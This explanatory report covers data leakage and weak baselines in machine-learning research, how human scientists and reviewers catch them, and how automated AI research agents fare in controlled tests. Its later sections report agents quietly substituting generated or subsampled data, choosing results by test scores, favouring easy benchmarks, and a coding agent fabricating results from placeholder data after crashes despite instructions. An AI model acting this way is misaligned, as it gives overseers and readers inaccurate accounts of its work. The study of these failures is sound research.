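# Can AI systems detect and correct methodological flaws in their own experiments?

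## What are data leakage and weak baselines, and why do they go unnoticed?

Data leakage and weak baselines are two errors of experimental design in machine learning. Data leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use, such as the data reserved for the final test, reaches the model or influences how it is built, which inflates the measured score. A baseline is the existing or simple method against which researchers compare a new one. If the baseline is outdated, badly tuned or given fewer resources than the new method, it is weak and makes the new method look better than it is. Human researchers have made both errors for decades. They have mattered more since 2024, when AI systems began to run whole experiments and write up the results, often without a person reading the code behind each number.

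### Training, validation and test data

A typical experiment starts with a set of cases, such as patients. Each case has features (age, blood pressure, the activity of certain genes) and a label (ill or healthy). The model learns from the features and labels of some of the cases, the training set, in order to predict the labels of new cases. Its error on the training cases is a poor guide to how well it will predict new ones, because a flexible enough model can memorise the training set. Researchers therefore hold other cases back. They use a validation set to choose between versions of a method, and a test set to measure the chosen version once. The test set has to be separate from the validation set because choosing a version also fits the method to the validation cases. The version that scores best on those cases does so partly through luck.

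Researchers often use cross-validation when data are scarce. *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap*, a set of course slides, describes the usual procedure. Researchers divide the cases into K equal parts, where K is usually 5 or 10. They leave out one part, fit the model to the other K − 1 parts, and record its error on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and average the K errors. Each case is tested once, by a model that was not trained on it.

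All of this rests on a simple piece of statistics. Take a model f that was final before anyone looked at the held-out cases. Its average error on those cases is then an unbiased estimate of its error on new cases of the same kind:

E[error of f on the held-out set] = error of f on new cases

The equation holds only if the held-out cases had no influence on f, a condition that leakage violates. Here f means everything that goes into a prediction, including how the features are rescaled and which ones are used.

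### The kinds of leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sorted data leakage into eight types, based on reviews of errors in 17 scientific fields.

Four of the types come from a failure to keep training and test data apart. The crudest is to have no test set and report the error on the training data. A less obvious one is to preprocess all the data together, for instance by filling in missing values using the whole dataset, or by balancing a rare class with copies of its members before the split, so that copies of the same case land on both sides. A third is to use all the data, including the test cases, to choose the model's features. Finally, the original dataset may contain duplicates, and a random split will put some of them on both sides.

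Another type of leakage comes from features that stand in for the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure using blood-pressure medication as a feature. Patients who take such drugs have usually already been diagnosed, so the prediction is trivial for them, and the feature is missing for new patients. Catching this requires someone who knows what the column means, because inspecting the split would not reveal it. Kapoor and Narayanan did not subdivide this type because judging whether a feature is legitimate depends so much on the problem.

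The remaining three types arise when the test data come from the wrong time or population. A model that forecasts future events must not train on data from after the test period. Training and test cases must also be independent in the way that the claim requires. If a study of tissue images puts images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, it measures performance on patients the model has already seen while claiming something about new ones. Finally, the test set may be a biased sample. One study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and this made the test easier. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage, and strictly speaking nothing has leaked to the model. They include it because it has the same cause as other leakage (a spurious link between features and outcome) and the same effect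 (an inflated score).

Language models have made duplicates between training and test data harder to check for. Their developers train them on enormous collections of web text and often do not disclose the contents, so a model's training data may include a public test set without the researcher knowing. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured the effect in security research by deliberately leaking test data. When they mixed 20% of the test data into a model's additional training, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, a gain that researchers could easily mistake for a real improvement. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

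### A worked example of leakage

The standard illustration comes from Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). There are 50 cases, 25 in each of two classes, and each case has 5,000 features. Every feature is a random number with no connection to the class, so no method can do better than a coin toss on new cases, and the true error rate is 50%. An analyst who does not know this proceeds as follows:

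1. Compute the correlation of each feature with the class labels, using all 50 cases, and keep the 100 strongest features.
2. Build a classifier from those 100 features. The textbook uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the class of the most similar known case.
3. Estimate the classifier's error by cross-validation.

The estimated error averaged 3% over 50 simulations. The course slides describe the same set-up with a different classifier, logistic regression, and give an estimated error of zero.

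Chance correlations explain the result. With 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Most of the 5,000 features therefore correlate very weakly with the labels, but about 2% of them, or 100 features, will by chance have a correlation stronger than 0.33, positive or negative. Step 1 keeps those 100. On a typical one, the averages of the two classes differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Each gap is small, but all 100 occur in the same 50 cases, so together they separate the two classes well.

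Cross-validation in step 3 does not correct this. Suppose it leaves out five cases and trains on the other 45. Those five were already used in step 1, where each feature was selected partly because it happened to fit them. The features therefore fit them again when they become the test cases.

Each round of cross-validation should instead set aside its five cases first, use the other 45 to choose 100 of the 5,000 features and train the classifier, and then test it on the five. Features that match the labels of the 45 cases by chance don't help to predict the other five, so the estimate returns to about 50%. In the slides' words, choosing the features "is a form of training", so it belongs inside the validation.

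The damage varies greatly between datasets. *Cross-validating model selection* (Fox and Monette, 2026) reports a milder case with 1,000 cases and 100 random features, from which an automatic procedure kept 15. The best achievable squared error was 1. Cross-validating after the selection gave an estimate of 0.96, with a margin of uncertainty that included 1, and cross-validating the whole procedure gave 1.07. On a real dataset about married women's employment, with only seven features to choose from, both methods gave an error rate of about 33%. The same mistake can therefore change the estimated error rate by 47 percentage points or not at all, and somebody who has made it several times without harm has little reason to suspect it later.

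Experts have also disagreed about how far the rule extends. The textbook warns against using the labels to select features, but the same passage exempts steps that ignore the labels, such as keeping the features that vary most. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that this exemption is unsafe. Even rescaling the features or filtering them by variance can bias the estimate in either direction if the held-out cases are included. The size of the bias depends on the data distribution, the preprocessing step, the model and the sizes of the training and held-out sets. Their remedy is to learn every transformation from the training set alone and then apply it unchanged to the held-out cases. Yet they found that the user guide of LIBSVM, a widely used software package, recommended scaling all the data before splitting them.

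### Weak baselines and a worked example

Unlike leakage, which distorts a single score, a weak baseline can distort the comparison between two methods even when both scores are measured correctly. The most familiar weak baseline is an outdated method that better ones have replaced. A poorly tuned baseline is harder to notice. A researcher may spend weeks choosing settings for the new method but run the old one with the software's defaults, so the old method loses because of its settings rather than its merits.

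Unequal numbers of attempts have a similar effect, and here one can calculate the size of the illusion. Suppose that a new method and a baseline are equally good, and that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, because training involves random choices. The researcher runs the baseline once. She tries 50 variants of the new method, none of them truly better than another, and reports the best. If the scores follow a normal distribution and are independent, the expected value of the best of n runs lies above the true average by

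n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard deviations, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. For n = 50 this comes to about 2.25. The single baseline run is on average neither lucky nor unlucky, so the new method appears to win by about 2.25 points although there is no difference at all. It will also win nearly every time. Among 51 equally good runs each has the same chance of being the highest, so the baseline comes out on top only once in 51 experiments.

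Ten variants are enough to produce most of the effect, with an expected lead of 1.54 points compared with 2.51 for a hundred. Real variants are seldom fully independent, since they share code and a test set, and this shrinks the lead. With a correlation of 0.5 between all the scores, the expected lead from 50 variants would be about 1.6 points. It would fall to zero if the baseline also got 50 attempts, or if the winning variant were run again with new random choices and new test data.

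This example combines two faults. The baseline got fewer resources, and the researcher ran many variants and reported the one that scored best on the test data, which is post-hoc selection. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) likens post-hoc selection to training on the test set. The two are closely alike, since in both cases the test data help decide what the researcher reports.

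Leakage can also create or inflate a model's advantage over a baseline, because a more flexible model often gains more from it. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had complete code and data available. Four claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and these were the only four in which they found leakage. One paper had filled in missing values for training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with values filled in that way, and one had used features that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models' advantage vanished in three papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The older models were also weak baselines, because researchers had built them to explain past wars and never tuned them for prediction.

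### Why the errors go unnoticed

Neither error stops the program, whereas an ordinary programming mistake often causes a crash or an absurd output. In the example with 5,000 features, every line of code does what its author intended, and the correlations and cross-validation are each computed correctly. The only error is the order of two steps. With a weak baseline, even the order is right, and running the code doesn't reveal that the rival method should have been tuned more.

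Both errors also tend to produce the result the researcher hoped for. People look for mistakes when a score disappoints them and stop looking when it pleases them, so errors that raise the score go unnoticed for much longer than errors that lower it. *A Case Study*, from an online statistics text, describes a researcher who had 75 samples in each of two classes and about 10,000 features, and wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. A broad search with sound cross-validation reached just under 60%. According to reading-group notes on the same case, also headed *A case study*, the researcher then tried to condense the features, which made things worse, and next tested every feature for a link with the outcome and kept the top 300. This is the leaky procedure from the worked example, and the researcher reached it through a series of reasonable-looking attempts to improve a disappointing score.

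These flaws are hard to notice from the finished paper. A sentence such as "we selected 100 features and evaluated the model with ten-fold cross-validation" could describe either the correct order of steps or the wrong one. Kapoor and Narayanan count 294 affected papers but call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews they drew on examined only the text of papers, which may not reveal errors in code. In the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, they mention a cancer study in *Nature* that gathered over 600 citations before anyone found its leakage. Readers would also be unable to see the 49 discarded variants in the baseline example, because authors don't have to list them.

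Authors seem mostly unaware of these flaws in their own papers, or at least don't mention them. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls, including leakage, in 72 papers on language models and security, and found that the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Some authors may have left them out deliberately. But a high score caused by leakage looks the same to an author as one caused by a good idea, and an author who believes in the idea is likely to credit it for the score.

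### Automated researchers and four abilities

An automated researcher, or agent, is an AI system that designs, runs and reports experiments with little or no human help. It combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Luo and colleagues divide the work into proposing a hypothesis, running the experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The AI Scientist, an early system from 2024, did all four but relied on fixed code templates. Its second version drops the templates and searches through a branching tree of possible experiments. Agent Laboratory lets a person step in at any stage or stay out entirely. Most such systems do research on machine learning, where an experiment is a program and needs no laboratory. Papers produced with them, with varying amounts of human help, have passed peer review at workshops and at one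 main conference. Such a system can easily try 50 variants, so the conditions of the baseline example can arise in its ordinary work.

Whether an automated researcher can deal with flaws in its own experiments depends on four abilities, and it may have some without the others.

An agent may avoid introducing a flaw without understanding it. Some software libraries bundle preprocessing and the model into one unit and repeat both inside each round of cross-validation. An agent that copies this pattern out of habit will avoid the 5,000-feature error even if it cannot say what the error is, so a sound experiment does not prove that the agent would notice the flaw in another experiment.

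Detecting a flaw means recognising one that already exists, whether from a description, code or a suspicious result. For example, an agent might read its own program and point out that the feature selection ran on all 50 cases.

After detecting a flaw, an AI system must judge how much of the result survives. Fox and Monette's examples show why this is a separate skill from detection. Selection before cross-validation made almost no difference to the result for the employment data, but it accounts for the entire result in the textbook case. An agent that lists the problem as a minor limitation and then reports 97% accuracy has detected the flaw but misjudged its effect.

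Finally, to correct the flaw, the agent has to change the procedure, rerun the experiment and replace the old result with the new one. In the textbook case, that means reporting that the features predict nothing, even though they seemed to predict almost everything in the first attempt. Repairing the code but keeping the old number does not correct the flaw, nor does deleting the awkward sentence from the paper.

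## How do human scientists catch these errors?

Human scientists mostly catch leakage and weak baselines in other people's work, often years after publication. The best-documented discoveries came from researchers who had some reason to doubt the result, obtained the original code and data, and reran the experiment. Peer reviewers, who often see only the text, miss most errors. Authors also find mistakes in their own papers but seldom announce them.

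### Checking the code behind published results

Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers across 22 reviews in 17 fields, from radiology to computer security. In each review, researchers looked for errors in papers from their own field, and all 22 reported leakage. The count is not an error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not search for reviews systematically, but they say that many of the systematic reviews found such flaws in most of the papers covered.

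Their own study of civil-war prediction went further than most of these reviews because they also corrected the errors and recalculated the results. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. They read all 12, checked the code, and re-ran the analysis wherever they found a mistake. Four of the papers had leakage, and the advantage they claimed for complex models largely disappeared after correction. All four had appeared in leading journals of political science or international relations. The 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, says in its abstract that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

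Kapoor and Narayanan checked the eight papers with modest claims as closely as the four with striking ones, which is how they could tell that the errors were confined to the striking claims. They also found that a paper without leakage may still fail to support its conclusion. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or margin of uncertainty. One paper tested its model on data containing only 11 outbreaks of civil war. It reported a score of 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over four others could easily have been chance.

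### Running the comparison again with a better baseline

Somebody has to know of a stronger baseline, or look for one, to expose a weak one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, exposed weak baselines in work on partial differential equations that describe fluid motion. Standard solvers divide space into a grid of cells, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many papers claim that a neural network produces the answer faster.

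McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because a standard solver can be sped up by accepting a less accurate answer. The standard solver must also be efficient for that equation, since efficient solvers can be orders of magnitude faster than inefficient ones. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one condition, even though McGreivy and Hakim gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The papers that met both conditions tended to report smaller improvements.

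McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard solver beat the neural network. In the most cited of the ten papers, the network had seemed up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64 by 64 grid. Compared with a different solver on a 7 by 7 grid, it was 7 times faster. Another paper had claimed a 12-fold speed-up over two iterative solvers, which improve an answer step by step, but a direct solver was 35 to 500 times faster than the network. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

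Few reviewers could have done this. McGreivy and Hakim work in plasma physics and studied only fluid equations because they knew that area best. They write that even people with years of experience find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, had a similar problem with simpler baselines. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for this task. Where code or data was missing, they wrote to all the authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce 7 of the 18 papers.

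For those seven neural networks, the researchers kept the original data, settings and, with few exceptions, measures of success. They separated the code that scored the recommendations from the code that produced them, so that every method was scored the same way. Then they added simple baselines, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, and used an automatic search to try 35 combinations of settings for each. Six of the seven networks often lost to these baselines. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked better than any other method.

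*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger version of the study, covered 26 papers. The researchers could reproduce 12, and established non-neural methods outperformed 11 of those. Whether they would also outperform the other 14 remains unknown, because the comparison requires working code and data.

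A re-run can also be unfair in the opposite direction, against the network. Each network was compared with several tuned alternatives, and the best of several has an advantage from luck alone, just as the best of 50 variants does. But luck is not a convincing explanation here, because in one of the papers at least two simple methods beat the network on every measure on two of the three datasets.

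With access to the code, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also found leakage they had not set out to find. In two of the seven papers, the authors had used the test set to decide how long to train their network. One of the two networks had since become a standard baseline for newer ones. Researchers who compare a new network only with an older one inherit any weakness in the older comparison, and a whole line of papers can report progress without outperforming a simple method.

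### What peer reviewers notice

In several experiments, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers found. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two weaknesses on average. A few spotted four or five, and a fair number spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found.

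In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a similar study with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, they put nine major and five minor errors into each of three accepted papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each one. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

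The error reviewers noticed most often was the biased assignment of patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection. So some reviewers probably saw the flaw and still thought the paper could be saved, although no revision can fix how patients were assigned once a trial is over. If so, they detected the flaw but gave it too little weight.

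Journals usually ask more than one person. If each reviewer finds 29% of the major errors, as with the first *BMJ* paper, three reviewers working independently would together find at most

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 64%

of them. They would reach that figure only if all the errors were equally easy to find. In practice reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous errors and miss the same obscure ones, so the true share is lower.

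Training reviewers helps a little. Schroter and colleagues compared reviewers given one of two kinds of training with an untrained group. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, the trained reviewers found significantly more major errors at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

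Planted errors are artificial, but reviewers do not seem to do better with real ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A more serious limitation is that the percentages do not carry over directly to machine learning, because all these papers were medical and the planted errors were not leakage or weak baselines.

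Leakage gets past peer review in computer science. Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and every paper had at least one of the nine pitfalls. Two researchers judged each paper separately and then settled their differences. They found leakage throughout 15 papers and in part of another 5. They rated it likely in a further 27, for example because the test data had been on the web before the language model's training ended. The total of 47 papers (65%) therefore includes many cases that nobody can prove. The 20 firmer cases alone are more than a quarter of the papers, even though published warnings about leakage had been available to researchers in the field for years. Ten of the 47 papers discussed the problem, including 7 of the 15 clearest cases but only 1 of the 27 likely ones.

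### Authors who doubt their own results

Authors know more about their experiments than any reviewer, including which analyses they tried and left out. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney et al., 2021) surveyed 316 researchers, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. More than a third of the respondents worked in psychology departments, and 43% did not name a department. The most common reason for losing confidence, given in 52% of cases, was a questionable research practice such as selective reporting. Only 17% of the cases were on public record. Among researchers who had not made their doubts public, 68% said they were not sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need a correction, and 33% worried about hurting their co-authors.

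Rohrer and colleagues recruited through social media and mailing lists, and they warn that the sample is not representative. People who had already thought about the subject may have been more likely to respond. Still, far more respondents privately doubted one of their findings than publicly corrected it, and only a severe bias could account for a gap that large.

They also collected 13 signed statements from psychologists about specific papers, several of which describe how the error was discovered. Julia Strand had reported that a moving circle on a screen made speech in noise less tiring to follow. When she tried to replicate and extend the study, she found that her program's timer had a delay in the condition without the circle, which made people's responses in that condition look slow. She contacted the journal, reanalysed the data and published corrected results.

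In other cases an outsider found the error. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had published their data and code with a paper on hormones and make-up. A colleague who wanted to use the files for a statistics workshop noticed a problem with the main analysis. Within days Jones and DeBruine agreed that the key effect was no longer significant, and they asked the journal to retract the paper. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more often managers. Uri Simonsohn expanded their dataset and compared names of similar frequency, and the effect disappeared. The three then published the new result together.

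Richard Lucas's statement illustrates why authors miss such errors. He had excluded some participants because they seemed to have misunderstood the instructions, and he still finds that explanation convincing. But he admits he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the first results had come out as he wanted.

Reviewers and editors can add to the problem. Christopher Chabris recalls that he and his co-author submitted two experiments on chess masters and were asked to remove one because its main result fell just short of statistical significance. They complied, so readers saw only the successful experiment.

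McGreivy and Hakim estimated how much authors leave out by comparing the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers with 60 papers on a type of neural network that researchers generally know to be slower. In the first group, 80% of the papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract. In the second group, 8% did, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, not proof, because the groups may differ in other ways. But authors may have known about much of the weakness that seems undetected and not reported it.

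### Checks made before the result is known

If a hoped-for result affects where people look for errors, one remedy is to decide how to do the analysis before there is any result. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect or examine the data. Chabris and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding unusual trials and picked an uncommon one that favoured their hypothesis. He says he would now preregister the rule. In the example of the 50 variants, a preregistered plan might give the baseline 50 attempts too and allow only one run on the test set, for the variant that did best on the validation set. Readers could then compare the paper with the plan.

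A preregistered plan can still be flawed. A researcher could preregister a plan to choose 100 features using all 50 cases, follow it exactly, and still have leakage. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the experiment begins, and if they approve it, the journal promises to publish whatever the result. Reviewers therefore see the flaw while it is still easy to fix, and authors no longer need to beat the baseline to get published. McGreivy and Hakim recommend the format to machine-learning journals and conferences.

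In a blind analysis, researchers can see the data but not the answer while they decide how to do the analysis. A colleague may add a secret number to the measurements or hide which group is which, and reveal the truth only when the analysis is final. Researchers can also have someone who does not know the answer do the coding. Rebecca Willén studied whether court criteria could distinguish true from false confessions. She had interviewed the offenders and knew which confessions were true when she scored them, and a second scorer who did not know reached different conclusions. Her article did not mention that her knowledge might explain the difference.

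Organisers of prediction competitions add another safeguard by keeping the test data secret until the end, so that it cannot influence participants' models. In ordinary research the same person usually holds all the data from the start, which Kapoor and Narayanan see as a frequent cause of leakage. They propose instead that authors answer 21 written questions, such as why each feature is legitimate. They found that the questions would have exposed every error in the four flawed civil-war papers, though this was an easy test because they already knew the errors. They also point out that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

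### Results that are too good to be true

The easiest check is to ask whether the result is plausible. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recommends spending an hour or two reading samples of the data, the model's outputs and the scores. A student once showed him a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, and he told the student that test data had probably leaked. In another case, a software bug gave two systems exactly the same score. In a reproducibility project, Reiter's group found bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in every paper whose experiments they reproduced.

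Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found a faulty test set in this way. One of the seven papers they tested had used three datasets. On two of them, the network lost to every baseline, even the one that recommends the most popular items to everybody. On the third, for which the original authors had supplied their own split into training and test data, it found 50% more of the relevant items than the best baseline. This led Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues to inspect the split. The paper described it as random, but the test set contained a mix of popular and unpopular items that random selection was very unlikely to produce. With a new random split, the network lost again. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the original authors about the original split but received no explanation.

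A researcher can also test her procedure on a case where she knows the right answer. In the example of the 5,000 random features, she could shuffle the labels, so that no feature has any real connection with them, and rerun the whole procedure. A sound procedure would now have an error rate of about 50%. The leaky one would still have an error rate of about 3%, which would reveal the flaw, because no valid method can predict labels assigned at random.

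Researchers run these checks only if a score looks suspicious or if they routinely check every score. When a researcher tries 50 variants of a method and reports the best, a two-point lead over the baseline looks like ordinary progress, and shuffling the labels would not reveal that the baseline got only one attempt. Kapoor and Narayanan add that researchers in many fields do not know how well their outcomes can be predicted, so even a greatly inflated score may not look odd to them.

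### A realistic standard for AI systems

Human researchers make errors and reviewers miss some of them, so AI systems should not be measured against perfection. Catching errors in human science depends on outsiders who have access to data and code, time to use them and a reason to look. When any of these is missing, errors can go uncorrected for years. A model that finds three of nine planted errors in a manuscript matches the average *BMJ* reviewer, but that is a low standard for a system whose results nobody else will check.

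AI systems also have to be compared with people doing the same task. Reviewers who read a text, specialists who spend months re-running ten experiments, and authors who reconsider their own work are doing different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. An automated researcher has an advantage over most human reviewers because it already has the code and data and can easily repeat an experiment. But it is not an outsider when it reviews its own work, and a good score gives it no more reason to look for mistakes than it gave Lucas.

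## How often do automated researchers make these errors?

In the few controlled tests so far, automated researchers did not train on test data, but they often used test scores to decide which result to report. Some also replaced the data they were supposed to use without saying so. There is less evidence on weak baselines, and it comes mostly from individual cases.

Luo and colleagues ran the most careful experiments, testing Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four related faults: leakage, post-hoc selection, choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), and reporting only the most flattering measure of success.

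### A test for leakage

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the language models could not have seen the data during training. Each case is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. Rows are labelled as accepted if they meet every condition of a hidden rule, and as rejected otherwise. The rule might require, for example, that the row contains exactly three triangles and that its fourth symbol is red. The automated researcher has to develop a model that predicts whether a new row is accepted or rejected.

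For the leakage test, each system received 20,000 training cases, 5,000 validation cases and 10,000 test cases. Luo and colleagues had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, in some runs only in the validation and test sets and in others in all three sets. The flipped labels put a ceiling on honest test scores. Suppose a model has learned the hidden rule perfectly. It classifies every test row correctly, but 20% of the test labels are now wrong, so it scores 80%. Nothing in a row reveals whether its label is one of the flipped ones. A model can therefore beat the ceiling by more than luck only if it has seen the test labels:

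highest honest score = 1 − share of flipped labels

Luo and colleagues told the systems that the best previous score equaled this ceiling, but did not mention the flipped labels. Each system completed 20 runs.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% where the limit was 70%. Its code in that run used only part of the data provided. Chance affects scores more when the test set is smaller. With 1,000 test cases, for instance, a score that should be 70% has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so 71% would be unremarkable. In another run, Agent Laboratory generated its own dataset, citing faster training or prototyping in its log. Neither of the two finished papers mentioned the change in data.

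The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of its 20 runs and reported 100% accuracy in three of them. It had drawn a smaller sample or generated new data, which presumably lacked the flipped labels, so the cause was again not leakage. Some papers did not disclose this, so a reader would have seen perfect accuracy on a benchmark where the best previous score was 70% or 80%.

"Fabrication" is too strong a word for most of these errors. Luo and colleagues use it once, for datasets that The AI Scientist v2 made up when its plan did not specify a benchmark. They describe a system that did run experiments, but on the wrong data. Readers are still misled, because the reported number does not measure what the paper claims.

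Neither system trained on test data in any of the 40 runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Luo and colleagues supplied data that they had already split, with a script to load it. The rows of symbols had no missing values to fill in, no repeated patients and no dates, so most of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage could hardly arise. The ceiling also reveals only large leaks. If a method honestly scores 60% and gains ten points from leakage, it still stays below 80%. And 20 runs are few. Even if the test could detect every leak, a system with no leakage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to

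1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

at the usual 95% confidence level. Still, leakage was rare enough that when Luo and colleagues later needed examples of it for an auditing experiment, they had to insert it by hand.

### Choosing results by their test scores

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both produce several candidate versions of a project and pick the most promising. Agent Laboratory gives each finished candidate a score between 0 and 1, while The AI Scientist v2 compares the candidates side by side. In both systems, the selection step has access to the test results as well as the training and validation results.

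Ordinary runs do not show whether validation or test scores determine the choice, because a candidate that does well on one usually does well on the other. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, choosing candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They had the scoring step choose among each five ten times, which made 200 trials per system. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate got the worst score, the second best got the second worst, and so on, and ran another 200 trials with everything else unchanged. A selection rule based on validation scores would have made the same choices as before.

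| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, before swap | Agent Laboratory, after swap | The AI Scientist v2, before swap | The AI Scientist v2, after swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

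Before the swap, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores. Afterwards, it chose that candidate in 49.0% of trials. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still picked the best candidate more often than any other. This may be because it scores candidates one at a time, which could make differences in test scores less noticeable, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

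The test score is real evidence of quality, so it is reasonable to consider it when choosing a candidate, and one with excellent validation results and terrible test results deserves suspicion. The error is reporting the same score afterwards as if it had played no part in the choice. If five candidates are equally good, the best of their five test scores will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high, by the formula used earlier for 50 variants. We can't infer from the swap how inflated the systems' scores are in normal use, when candidates differ in quality and validation and test scores mostly agree.

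This flaw lies in the scaffold's selection rule. The designers pass test results to the step that selects what to report, so it can recur in every project, and a better language model would not necessarily remove it. We can also infer little from it about whether the underlying model would recognise post-hoc selection in someone else's experiment.

### Easy benchmarks and flattering measures

Researchers can also make a method look good by choosing favorable tests. Luo and colleagues built 20 versions of the symbol task, from very easy to very hard, gave them random five-letter names and asked each system to choose four versions. In 1,000 runs per system, they listed the best previous score for each version, with higher scores for the easier ones. In another 1,000, they left these scores out. They shuffled the list for each run and stopped the runs before any experiment began.

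When The AI Scientist v2 could see the previous scores, 47.1% of the benchmarks it chose were in the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the scores, 18.0% were, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The system therefore seems to have preferred benchmarks with high scores. These percentages cover only the minority of runs in which it named its benchmarks, 350 with scores and 308 without. It is also unclear how much this preference would make a new method look better, because a high score is likely on an easy benchmark but the best previous score is also high, which leaves less room to beat it.

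Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, and it did not prefer easy ones. Hiding the previous scores made little difference (79.6%). Choosing this way is careless, but it does not favour any method when the list is randomly ordered.

Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting with two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They could make either measure come out lower than the other by flipping test labels only among the rows it weights more heavily. A system that reported selectively would report the higher one.

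When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first of two measures, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it reported neither, instead using something else such as the F1 score or the error on the training data. Luo and colleagues concluded that the choices were arbitrary rather than deceptive.

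### Results without an experiment

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found outright fabrication. In *MLR-Bench*, they collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out the experiments for ten of them. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the ten tasks, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment.

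In the agent's logs, this tended to happen after a program crashed or when a piece of software was missing. Instead of stopping or reporting the failure, the agent wrote code that generated plausible results, even when its instructions explicitly prohibited fabricating anything.

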